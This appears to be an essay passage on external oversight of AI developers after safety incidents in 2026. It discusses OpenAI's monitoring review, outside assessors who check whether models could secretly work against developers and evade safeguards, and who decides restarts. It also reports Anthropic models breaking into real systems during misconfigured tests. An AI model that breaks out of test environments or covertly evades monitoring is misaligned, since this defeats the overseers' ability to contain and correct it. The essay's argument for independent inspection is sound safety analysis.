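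OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. They assessed the system on or before 21 July, so their findings are also weak evidence about its condition in October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Under the review's terms, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to say that it had done so.

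ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased versions of a model.

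This comes much closer to the fourth condition than a pilot with two visitors, but access does not give assessors authority over the restart. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August. Unless the new version changes this, the company could restart the model even if assessors found that a repair had failed. OpenAI could make their work a condition of the restart by promising not to resume until they had reported, which would cause some delay.

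In August, Anthropic initially argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had broken into real systems during testing, and on 31 August it disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt made sense because the breaches had happened in misconfigured evaluations. Its length doesn't show that resuming was safe, which depends on whether someone repaired the test environments and then tried to break out of them.

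ITPro reports that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A developer that repaired only its own systems would therefore leave the shared fault in place. Each company would need evidence about Irregular's environment before resuming tests there, and one independent inspection could provide it for all three.
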